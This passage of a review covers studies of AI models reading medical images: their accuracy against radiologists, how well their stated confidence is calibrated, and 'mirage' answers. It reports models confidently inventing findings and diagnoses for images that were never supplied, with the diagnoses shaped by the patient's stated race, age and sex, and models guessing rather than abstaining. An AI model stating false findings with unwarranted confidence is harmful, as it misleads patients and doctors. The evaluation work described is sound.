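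Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models tend to stop at the first abnormality. Only two of the seven models identified both the broken thigh bone and the broken kneecap on one X-ray. On a hip X-ray, all seven missed a second, less obvious fracture. Such partly correct answers are dangerous because a patient or junior doctor who can see the first fracture has a reason to trust the rest.

Radiologists make this mistake too and call it satisfaction of search. ClinEdge had no human readers, so it can't show whether the models are more prone to it than people are. The models might also have missed the second hip fracture even if it had been the only one. Testing this would require comparing their answers on images with one fracture and with two. Sharma and colleagues identified the pattern from the graders' notes, and they suggest that future tests measure the share of findings in an image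 that a model reports.

The models also tended to fail the same cases. All seven failed 11 of the 32 cases, and on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice questions most of them picked the same wrong option. A patient who asks a second chatbot to check the first one's reading may therefore get the same wrong answer from both.

The 21% figure is not a good general measure of how well the models read images. Every case had to contain something the clinicians expected to trip up the models, such as a hidden finding or a misleading history. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the failure rates as everyday error rates. Many questions also asked for a treatment plan, so an answer could fail because it recommended the wrong operation, and radiologists don't usually choose operations.

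Anurag Sharma, an orthopaedic surgeon, selected the test's cases, wrote the questions and graded the answers. A panel of 19 physicians reviewed every case and grade. Sixteen of them are orthopaedic specialists, and none is listed as a radiologist. Aditya Sharma, an AI engineer who also worked on the test, is affiliated with the company FutrBridge. The team may charge AI developers for evaluations on its 28 unpublished cases, so it has some commercial interest in a test that current models fail. However, it saved all 224 conversations as links, which makes the grades easier to check than those of most studies.

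### Tests on a single disease

Narrower studies avoid some of these problems because they use many ordinary images of one condition. But they usually compare the models with a reference standard, without having radiologists take the same test.

The University of Washington's *AI fails to reliably detect pediatric pneumonia on X-ray* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 averaged 31% accuracy on children's chest X-rays that showed bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia or no abnormality. Random guessing among three equally common answers would be right 33% of the time, so the models did no better than chance. Part of the task was unreasonable, because doctors often can't tell bacterial from viral pneumonia on an X-ray either, but that doesn't excuse the models' 18% accuracy on normal X-rays.

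A much larger study from Türkiye, *Performance of multimodal large language models* (2026), covers bone tumours. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the researchers gave five models 3,646 X-rays from a public collection, along with each patient's age and sex. About half of the X-rays showed no tumour, and 228 showed a malignant one. The models had to detect any lesion and classify it as benign or malignant.

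| Model | Lesions detected | Tumour-free X-rays passed as clear | Malignant lesions called malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 68.9% | 91.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 20.1% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 3.8% | 85.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 82.3% | 53.3% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 62.0% | 53.3% | 2.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected nearly every lesion because it reported one on nearly every X-ray. Its 85.1% for malignant tumours is misleading for the same reason. The study reports an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of positive calls that are right:

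F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2 both made more errors on malignant tumours than would be acceptable from a radiologist reading these X-rays alone. Claude had a sensitivity of 0.851 and an F1 score of 0.191, which implies a precision of about 11%. Roughly nine out of ten patients whose X-rays it called malignant did not have a malignant tumour. ChatGPT was right about 69% of the time when it called a lesion malignant, but it missed 71% of the patients who had a malignant tumour.

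*Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2 on more than 10,000 chest X-rays and found high specificity but low sensitivity. A patient could not safely have relied on one of these models to rule out a collapsed lung.

### How the choice of cases changes the result

In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tests full of rare diseases can make models look better than they are. They compared 360 English teaching cases from Eurorad, a public case library, with 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. Rare diseases made up 46% of the teaching cases and 9% of the routine ones.

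Each of ten models had to list five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two radiologists gave each diagnosis a quality grade *S* from 0 (wrong) to 3 (right about the disease, its location and its cause). A weight *W* then fell from 1.0 for the first diagnosis on the list to 0.2 for the fifth, and the model's score for the case was its best combination of the two:

score = max(*W*ᵢ × *S*ᵢ)

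A complete diagnosis in second place therefore earns 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points, while a vague but correct one in first place earns 1. No model averaged more than 1.5 on either set. When given images, OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.14 on the teaching cases and 0.79 on the routine ones, and the other commercial models also did worse on routine cases. Chinese open models did better on routine cases. InternVL3-78B, for example, averaged 0.75 on them and 0.48 on the teaching cases.

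Developers may have trained their models on Eurorad's cases, which have been published online since 1999, whereas the hospital's cases were never public. That would explain why the commercial models did better on the supposedly harder Eurorad cases. The two sets also differ in other ways. For example, a typical teaching case had six images and a routine one had two. Language doesn't seem to explain the gap, because every model's average score fell when Wu and colleagues translated the Chinese histories into English.

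Scores can also depend on whether a model gets selected images or the full scan. In the hospital cases, a radiologist had picked out the most informative slices. When the models instead got the full CT or MRI scans as video, at ten frames per second, all eight that could process this much input scored lower, by 5% to 31%. They apparently had trouble finding the slices that mattered. Finding those slices is a large part of a radiologist's job, and a test that supplies a single well-chosen slice, like Radiology's Last Exam, doesn't measure it. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle long scans better.

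The form of the question can matter even more. *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day questions* (Morton, 2025) reported that the best model matched expert radiologists on the Radiological Society of North America's "Case of the Day" questions. In OwnYourAI's *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.3% on Japan's certification exam, above the 65% to 83% scored by newly certified radiologists. Yet it scored 51% to 57% on Radiology's Last Exam.

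The questions on the Japanese exam provide more information. AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* describes an earlier study of the exam in which 233 questions came with 477 images, about two each, as well as text. A model can sometimes do well using the text alone.

Giving models a list of possible answers also narrows the gap, but doesn't close it. *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) used 106 multiple-choice questions with images of the brain and nervous system. Expert neuroradiologists got 91.5% right, compared with about 68% for GPT-5 and about 70% for Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 was 24 percentage points behind the experts on this test and 53 points behind on Radiology's Last Exam, where it had to come up with the diagnosis itself.

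ClinEdge allows a more direct comparison, because it presents six of its scenarios both as a multiple-choice question and as an open one, with the same patient and images. The seven systems answered both versions, which gives 42 pairs of answers. In 16 pairs, the system passed only one version. This was the open version in ten pairs and the multiple-choice version in six.

Sharma and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why systems did worse on some cases and better on others when given a list of options. A system can pass an open question by mentioning every reasonable answer, but not when it must choose one. The options can also give hints. For the patient with the broken thigh bone and kneecap, four systems passed with a list of options and two without one. Some of the changes may be random, since each system answered each version once and can give different answers to the same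 question. But chance is unlikely to explain one neck case, where all seven systems passed the open version and only one passed the multiple-choice version.

### Do these results still apply?

Critics commonly object that all these studies test models nobody uses any more, and they are often right about the models. Wu and colleagues submitted their paper in January 2026 and published it in August, when even one of their more recent models, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, was more than a year old.

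On Radiology's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29% in August 2025, and its successor scored 51% in November. On the exam's second version, which has 200 cases, the best model's raw accuracy is close to that of radiologists, according to The Decoder. GPT-5's score of 30% is therefore badly outdated as a measure of the current state of AI in radiology.

Newer models may still have the problems found in older ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* (2026) reported in January that Brin and colleagues had used data from their GPT-4V study to assess GPT-5 and concluded that it was still far from ready for clinical use. ClinEdge tested models from 2026 and found that they still missed second fractures, although its cases can't be compared with those of earlier studies.

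The most recent evidence on diagnosis comes from skin images, which are read by dermatologists rather than radiologists. In October 2026, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the most capable general-purpose models at the time, on two images each of 200 biopsied skin lesions. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) reports that both models picked the right diagnosis out of six for about 42% of the lesions. A small image-recognition network from 2015, which Lynch had trained for about 20 minutes on public skin images, got 62%. The lesions were harder than average, because a doctor had been worried enough to biopsy every one of them, and the network had the advantage of training on similar images.

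As of early December 2026, no published study seems to compare radiologists with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Gemini 4 model. The yes/no tests by Gurram and colleagues include Gemini 4 Argon, but deciding whether an image contains a polyp is much easier than naming a disease without a list of options. The newest models may well be better at diagnosis than the ones in these studies. Developers can easily test this, since Radiology's Last Exam and ClinEdge both offer to run new models on their unpublished cases.

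## Does a model's stated confidence show when it is wrong?

A model that often gets the diagnosis wrong could still be useful if it stated low confidence on those cases, because a doctor would know which answers to check. In most tests so far, however, models' stated confidence is much too high and a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Asking the same question many times gives a somewhat better warning, because a model's answers tend to vary more when it is wrong. But this can't catch an error the model repeats every time.

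### Expected calibration error

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into groups by stated confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each group, they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. Then they average these differences, giving more weight to larger groups:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

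Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i* and *N* is the total. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0, and a model that always states 100% confidence and is always wrong scores 1.

Wang and Li asked each model in HalluCXR to state its confidence from 0 to 100%. Qwen2-VL stated 100% in 89% of its answers, and 73.6% of those answers contained errors. Only 26.4% of this group was right, so the group alone contributes

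0.89 × |0.264 − 1.00| ≈ 0.66

to the model's total of 0.725. GPT-5.1 scored 0.411, which means that its stated confidence and its actual rate of being right differed by about 41 percentage points on average. LLaVA-NeXT scored 0.282, BiomedCLIP 0.181 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.113.

These scores probably cover only some of the outputs. If the 89% referred to all of Qwen2-VL's outputs, at least 23% would have been free of errors, but the keyword program classed only 17.7% as error-free. Many outputs were probably left out because they had no confidence figure that a program could extract. Wang and Li excluded InternVL2 from the analysis for this reason.

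This could explain why Gemini 3 Flash did so well. It made errors in 71.2% of all its outputs, so an ECE of 0.113 across all of them would require an average stated confidence of 40% or less. That is hard to reconcile with Wang and Li's remark that five of the six models fabricated findings on normal films with near-perfect confidence. On yes/no questions alone, Gemini 3 Flash was right 79.2% of the time, and a typical confidence of 90% would give an ECE of about 0.11. If most of the usable figures came from yes/no questions, the score is low mainly because "yes" was usually the right answer.

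Confidence figures are also hard to interpret for long descriptions. A model might state 90% confidence in its main finding, get that finding right and get a minor one wrong. Wang and Li would count the whole output as wrong. Tests with a single diagnosis or a yes/no answer therefore measure calibration more cleanly.

A model can have a very low calibration error and still give confidence figures that don't show which answers are wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence in every answer. Its ECE is 0, but a doctor can't tell which fifth of the answers to distrust. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a study of open language models on Spain's entrance exam for specialist medical training, also distinguishes between being well calibrated and separating right answers from wrong ones. Confidence has to do both before anyone can use it to decide which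 cases to pass to a human.

A common measure of this separation is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model that always states 80% would have an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin.

### High confidence in wrong diagnoses

*Diagnostic Performance and Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested three tools that anyone can open in a browser: ChatGPT 5.3 and two versions of X-ray Interpreter, one based on GPT-4.1 and the other on Gemini. The researchers used 257 X-rays from Radiopaedia, an online teaching collection, each either normal or showing one of seven kinds of bone tumour. They gave no patient history and asked for the most likely diagnosis and a confidence from 0 to 100%.

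| Tool | Average stated confidence | Main diagnosis right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray Interpreter (GPT-4.1) | 91.1% | 36.2% | 54.9 points |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 85.4% | 52.6% | 32.8 points |
| X-ray Interpreter (Gemini) | 88.6% | 56.1% | 32.5 points |

The least accurate tool stated the highest confidence. The researchers describe ChatGPT's calibration as "more appropriate" and Gemini's performance as comparatively balanced, but these descriptions are true only in comparison with GPT-4.1. A patient who believed ChatGPT's stated confidence of 85% would have greatly overestimated its chance of being right.

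All three tools also stated higher confidence when they identified no tumour. GPT-4.1 averaged 96.0% in those cases, compared with 84.0% when a tumour was present. This is worrying because GPT-4.1 missed 29.9% of the tumours and may well have stated particularly high confidence when it did.

The researchers also claim in their abstract that all the models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Their detailed results support this only for some kinds of tumour. They cite Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer that mostly affects children and young adults, as one example. But GPT-4.1 and ChatGPT gave no right answers on the 29 Ewing sarcoma images, so their confidence in right and wrong answers can't be compared. Gemini got only three right. The study is good evidence that the models were overconfident on average, but much weaker evidence that they were more confident when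 wrong.

### Asking the same question twenty times

A researcher can also estimate confidence by submitting a case repeatedly and counting how often the answer changes. Han, Shin and colleagues, in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (2026), compared this method with asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage. They took 94 multiple-choice cases from the website of the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine and gave each one 20 times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o.

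One of their measures is based on entropy, which is high when the answers are spread over many options and zero when they are all the same. If *p*ᵢ is the share of runs that chose option *i*, and there are *k* options, then:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

consistency = 1 − *H* / log₂ *k*

Another measure, the Top Weighted Score, combines consistency with stated confidence. For each option, the researchers multiply the share of runs that chose it by the average confidence the model stated when choosing it, and then they take the highest result. Han and colleagues give the example of a model that picks option A 12 times with an average confidence of 80% and option B 8 times with an average of 90%. With five options, the measures for this case are:

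| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average stated confidence in the most common answer | 80% |
| Share of runs giving the most common answer | 60% |
| Consistency based on entropy | 0.58 |
| Top Weighted Score | 48% |

A user who asked once would get A or B with a stated confidence of 80% or 90%, and would see no sign that the model gives a different answer in many other runs.

The Top Weighted Score was the only measure that correlated significantly with accuracy in all four models. Its AUC was 0.767 for GPT-5 and 0.826 for Gemini 3 Pro, which means that a right answer from Gemini would have a higher score than a wrong one about 83% of the time. The calibration error was 0.098 for GPT-5, 0.122 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.192 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-4o, the score's correlation with accuracy was only 0.22, too weak to be of much use.

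Some of the improvement in calibration comes from arithmetic. The Top Weighted Score multiplies stated confidence by a share that can't exceed 1, so it can never raise the figure. Lowering an overconfident model's confidence will usually improve its calibration, whether or not the score lowers it in the right cases. The AUC is therefore more convincing, but it is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.731 to 0.920) because Gemini made only 24 errors in 94 cases.

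Repetition also takes 20 times as much computing, and most people who upload a scan to a chatbot ask only once. A more basic limitation is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions and measured confidence by how stable each model's answers were when the question was repeated. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could lead to serious harm or delay. When the models had only the question and the options, stability averaged 94.9% for right answers and 87.8% for these dangerous errors.

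The models made a dangerous error in 12.0% of their answers. In 8.0% of all answers, they made a dangerous error with a stability of at least 80%. So a rule that flagged every answer with stability below 80% would have missed about two thirds of the dangerous errors. These questions were text only, and errors on images might be less stable. Still, a model that mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung could easily make that mistake 20 times in a row.

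### Radiology's Last Exam 2.0

The first version of Radiology's Last Exam, on which Datta and colleagues found radiologists far ahead of every model, scored only the diagnosis, but the second also scores confidence. The lab released its report on the second version, *Radiology's Last Exam 2.0: Are We Ready for Autonomous AI in Radiology?*, in July 2026, according to *Suvrankar Datta*, the Ashoka University profile page of the radiologist who leads the project.

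The Decoder reports that the lab gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Each reader could answer "I don't know" or give a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4. A right answer at high confidence earned full points, a wrong one at high confidence lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

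Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, close to that of the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest on a separate index of how well models hand cases over to a specialist. The index combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles by itself, and how well it refers the ones it is unsure about. The open models and the models trained for medicine did much worse. They answered nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence.

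Two readers with the same accuracy can get very different scores under this system. Suppose each case is worth up to 10 points and both readers get 120 of the 200 cases right with full confidence. The first gets the remaining 80 wrong with equal confidence and scores 10 × (120 − 80) = 400. The second answers "I don't know" on 60 of those 80, gets 20 wrong with full confidence, and scores 10 × (120 − 20) = 1,000. So a model can nearly match the radiologists' accuracy and still score well below them.

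Claude Fable 5 scored about 231 points below the radiologists. If it made at least 24 errors at full confidence, answering "I don't know" in those 24 cases would have put it ahead. The researchers say several models would have scored much better if they had guessed less. But to do that, a model has to identify its likely errors beforehand, and the bone-tumour and ultrasound tests suggest that models do this poorly.

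The radiologists got less than half the points, so they presumably made confident errors too or left many cases unanswered. Human confidence can also be badly calibrated. In *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success*, Gueta (2026) reports on an Israeli study in which professionals were very confident but got only about 37% of diagnoses right on difficult X-rays. A model doesn't need perfect calibration to match a radiologist on hard cases, but a doctor who is unsure can ask a colleague or order another scan.

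### What the scoring rule rewards

In an interview with ReachMD, Datta said each case is scored by multiplying the confidence rating by +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one. With a top rating of 4 and 200 cases, this would allow at most 800 points, but a maximum of 2,000 means 10 points per case. The lab presumably converts the ratings to another scale. If a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses at each confidence level, the basic incentive is the same on either scale.

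Suppose a model has a chance *p* of being right and stakes *s* points on its answer. Its expected score is

*p* × *s* − (1 − *p*) × *s* = *s* × (2*p* − 1)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than one half. With 4 points at stake, a model that is 60% likely to be right gains 0.8 points on average by answering. At 40% it loses 0.8 points on average, so it should answer "I don't know", which scores zero.

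The formula also shows that the rule doesn't reward an honest middle rating, because once *p* exceeds one half, a higher stated confidence always gives a higher expected score. On Datta's scale, a model with a 55% chance of being right would expect 0.4 points if it stated a confidence of 4, and only 0.2 if it stated 2. A model trained to maximise this score would answer with full confidence at 55% and give no answer at 45%.

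The Brier score, which Han and colleagues also calculated, doesn't have this problem. It is the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and stating the true probability of being right always gives the lowest expected score. If a model has a 55% chance of being right, stating 100% gives an expected score of 0.45, while stating 55% gives about 0.25.

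A threshold of one half may also be too low for medicine, where a wrong diagnosis can do much more harm than an unanswered question. A test can set a stricter threshold by making errors more expensive. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses *m*, answering pays only when

*p* > *m* / (*m* + 1)

so a penalty of 9 points would require a 90% chance of being right. For some diseases the threshold should be lower. A doctor would want to know at once about a 30% chance of a torn aorta, but a rule with equal gains and losses rewards a model for keeping that possibility to itself. No single threshold is right for every condition, and a score that counts all wrong diagnoses equally can't tell a harmless mix-up between two kinds of cyst from a missed cancer.

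### Do tests train models to guess?

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". On such a test, guessing never costs anything. A model that guesses at random on 1,000 questions with five options each will get about 200 points, while one that admits it doesn't know gets none. Developers use these tests to compare models and guide their training, so they may end up favouring models that guess. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and proposed penalties for wrong answers, according to *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*

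Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, accept the argument as part of the explanation for overconfidence, but their experiment suggests a limit to what better incentives can do. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. In other subjects, the predictions mostly tracked how consistent the models' answers were.

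A penalty for wrong answers helps a model abstain only when it has some internal sign that it doesn't know. If a model is consistently wrong in an unfamiliar subject, training of this kind may therefore leave it just as confident as before. The experiment used text questions, but the same problem could easily arise with an unusual scan.

In Radiology's Last Exam 2.0, many models answered nearly every case even though they were allowed to say "I don't know". Earlier training may have taught them to guess, or they may have had no way of detecting their errors. The study doesn't separate these explanations. A developer could do so by training the same model once with penalties for wrong answers and once without, then comparing how often each version gives a confident wrong diagnosis.

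Penalties can also make a model too cautious. A model that answered "I don't know" to all 200 cases would be useless, but it would score zero, which is higher than the score of a model that answered every case with full confidence and got most of them wrong. A test therefore has to report how many cases a model answers as well as how reliable those answers are, as the exam's handover index does.

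Developers can change how often their models guess. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved Muse Spark 1.1's hallucination rate because the model now declines to answer more often. It also reports that Grok 4.5 hallucinates more than its predecessor despite its greater knowledge.

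## Do the models base their answers on the image?

A model can describe a collapsed lung in detail without having received an X-ray. In *Mirage*, a Stanford study released in March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked leading general-purpose models questions about images without attaching them. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time.

The better models seem to base their answers at least partly on the image. When researchers change the image but keep the question the same, these models often change their answers, but they also keep many that the new image doesn't support.

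### Questions with nothing attached

Asadi and colleagues use the word "mirage" for a description of an image that nobody supplied. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, brain MRI, birds and car number plates. One question was what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". They sent the questions, without images or further instructions, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 through the companies' developer interfaces. GPT-5 then judged the answers, and any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage.

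Many of the answers were detailed. GPT-5 wrote a chest X-ray report under the usual headings and concluded that the heart and lungs were normal. Gemini 3 Pro described a large bright area on the left side of the brain and diagnosed a stroke. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed the textbook features of that tissue.

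Researchers testing models on images often instruct them to base all statements on the visual evidence. When Asadi and colleagues did this, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. The instruction was meant to keep the models closer to the image, but it also implies that an image was provided.

These rates are rough. Each model answered only ten questions per category, such as chest X-rays. GPT-5 also judged its own answers, and a refusal for another reason could count as a mirage if it didn't mention the image. Patients may get better results, because the models pointed out the missing image more often in the companies' ordinary chat apps. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question seemed to remove that protection.

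Newer models still rarely mention a missing image, at least on science questions. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 1,116 questions whose images had been removed. Only 9.2% of the 31,248 answers mentioned that a necessary image was missing.

### Why the invented findings are often serious

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a skin mole, 200 times each. They attached no images, although the prompt listed one attachment. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common individual results, but diseases were much more common overall. They included heart attacks and melanoma, which would need urgent action. The prompt asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged the model to name a disease.

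Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train the models. In training, a model gets an image, a question and the right answer, and a penalty called the loss falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. The best possible model that ignores the image does worse than the best one that uses it by exactly

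extra loss = *H*(answer | question) − *H*(answer | question, image)

where *H* is entropy, here the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question, or the question and the image, are known. Suppose that 95% of the training questions about a pneumothorax have the answer "yes". The entropy of the answer is then only 0.29 bits, so ignoring the X-ray costs at most 0.29 bits per question. If half the answers were "yes", it could cost up to 1 bit. When the question gives away most of the answer, training puts little pressure on the model to use the image.

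Ordinary training data pair every question with its own image, so a model is never rewarded for saying that the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it answers as if it had the most likely image for that question. People tend to collect medical images because they show something noteworthy, which would explain why the images that models invent so often show disease. The theory is plausible, but the big developers don't publish enough about their training for anyone to test it on their models.

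### How much of a test score needs the image?

A model that answers without the image can still be right. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six public tests, three of them medical, with and without the images. They then calculated a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical tests were towards the top of that range.

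The score makes no allowance for lucky guesses, which matters a good deal for multiple-choice questions. MedXpertQA-MM, a test of expert medical knowledge, has 2,000 questions with five options each, so random guessing would get 20% right. The last column below subtracts those 20 points from both accuracies before dividing:

| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Mirage score above chance |
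|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

The figures also contradict Asadi and colleagues' claim that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. It was the most accurate model with images and the least accurate without them, so its high score on this test came largely from the images.

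Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that can't process images, with 3 billion adjustable weights, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, with every X-ray removed. On questions kept back from training, it beat all the leading general-purpose models, and the average radiologist by more than 10%.

This model can't diagnose anyone from an X-ray. It learned patterns in the questions and answer options, such as which kinds of option tend to be right, from many thousands of examples that the radiologists never studied. The original language model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. The result is strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA, even one above the radiologists', doesn't show that a model can read X-rays.

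Some tests are much less exposed to this problem. Radiology's Last Exam gives no patient history and no answer options, so the text contains almost no clues.

### Why telling a model to guess lowers its score

To find questions that can be answered without the image, test designers often remove it and tell a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this check misses many such questions. They gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images, once with no comment and once telling it that the image had been removed and asking it to guess and give a reason. Its accuracy was lower on all three tests when it was told to guess. On a test of 30 academic subjects, it did better without the instruction in 23 subjects and worse in 5.

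Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the facts in the question when it is told to guess. Without that instruction, they think, it answers as it would with an image and makes more use of patterns in the test that are hard to put into words. The request for a reason may also have steered GPT-5.1 away from answers that it couldn't justify from the text. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred their explanation from the scores and didn't examine the model's internal workings.

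In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside two open models. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. They then trained simple classifiers to identify these answers from the model's internal values when the image was present. The best method, which compared matched pairs of answers, was right 96% to 97% of the time on a radiology test called VQA-RAD, but only 71% to 76% of the time on MedXpertQA.

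Ben-Levi and colleagues say this difference hints at two kinds of mirage. In one, the model relies on clues in the text. In the other, it forms something like an internal picture of an image that isn't there. If so, removing textual clues from tests and training data would help only with the first kind. They present this as a hypothesis. Their labels are also uncertain, because a model could use the image properly and still give the same answer it would have given without the image.

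### Removing the questions that text can answer

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean to make tests depend more on the images. Each model first takes the test without images. The researchers then delete every question that any model got right, and the models answer the remaining questions with the images.

This removed 74% to 77% of the questions from three tests. On the remaining MedXpertQA-MM questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 65.5% to 41.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 77.8% to 52.3%. On a microscopy test, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing.

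B-Clean also deletes many questions that do need the image. If three models guessed independently among five options, the chance that at least one would be right on a given question is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

so the procedure would delete about half of a test even if its text contained no clues at all. It also keeps the questions whose text points to a wrong answer, along with any whose official answer is a mistake, which makes the remaining test unusually hard. Asadi and colleagues say the new scores are suitable only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

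Another approach is to test models on questions that clinicians have chosen because they need the image. A Microsoft study, *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on 175 such questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025 preprint; published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026). GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them, well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o got only 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer, as a doctor would want it to.

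Gu and colleagues then looked for the source of these clues by replacing the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell as they replaced more options, reaching 20% with all four replaced. With images, it rose to 90.9%, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out. So GPT-5 apparently got its clues from the original set of options. It may have learned which diagnoses tend to appear together and which of them is usually right, or it may have memorised some of the questions, many of which are online.

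### How a patient's age, sex and race change the invented diagnosis

A model that has no image must base its diagnosis on the text, which may describe the patient. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a chest X-ray, a brain MRI and a skin mole without attaching the images. Each prompt stated that there was one attachment, gave the patient's age (32 or 65), sex and race (white, Black or brown), and asked for a diagnosis. Vohra ran each of the 36 combinations of 12 patient descriptions and three image types 100 times, and also ran the prompts without patient details.

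The table gives the most common diagnosis for some of these combinations and how often each model made it:

| Stated patient and image | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No details, chest X-ray | Pneumonia, 7% | None | Normal, 6% |
| White man, 32, chest X-ray | Pneumothorax, 54% | None | None |
| Black man, 32, chest X-ray | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Sarcoidosis, 43% | None |
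| Black woman, 32, chest X-ray | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Sarcoidosis, 13% | Sarcoidosis, 3% |
| White man, 65, brain MRI | Glioma, 63% | None | Atrophy, 1% |
| White man, 65, skin mole | Melanoma, 40% | Melanoma, 94% | None |

If a 32-year-old white man's chest X-ray had failed to upload, GPT-5.4 would have diagnosed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) more than half the time.

GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis at least once in 100 runs for all 36 combinations, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for only 6. These counts can mislead because they don't show how often a model invented a diagnosis for each combination. By Vohra's figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a diagnosis in 8 combinations, more than Claude, but never in more than 3 runs out of 100. Claude rarely invented a diagnosis for most patients but nearly always did for the older white man with a mole.

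Vohra measures the effect of the patient details with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two sets of results have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If *p* and *q* are the shares of each result without and with the details, and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, then:

JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p* / *m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q* / *m*)

Claude never gave a diagnosis for the mole when the prompt included no details about the patient. When the patient was described as an older white man, it diagnosed melanoma in 94% of runs and gave no diagnosis in the other 6%. The effect was about 0.83 (½ × 0.92 + ½ × 0.75), the largest in the study. Rewording the prompt changed the results far less, by at most 0.08.

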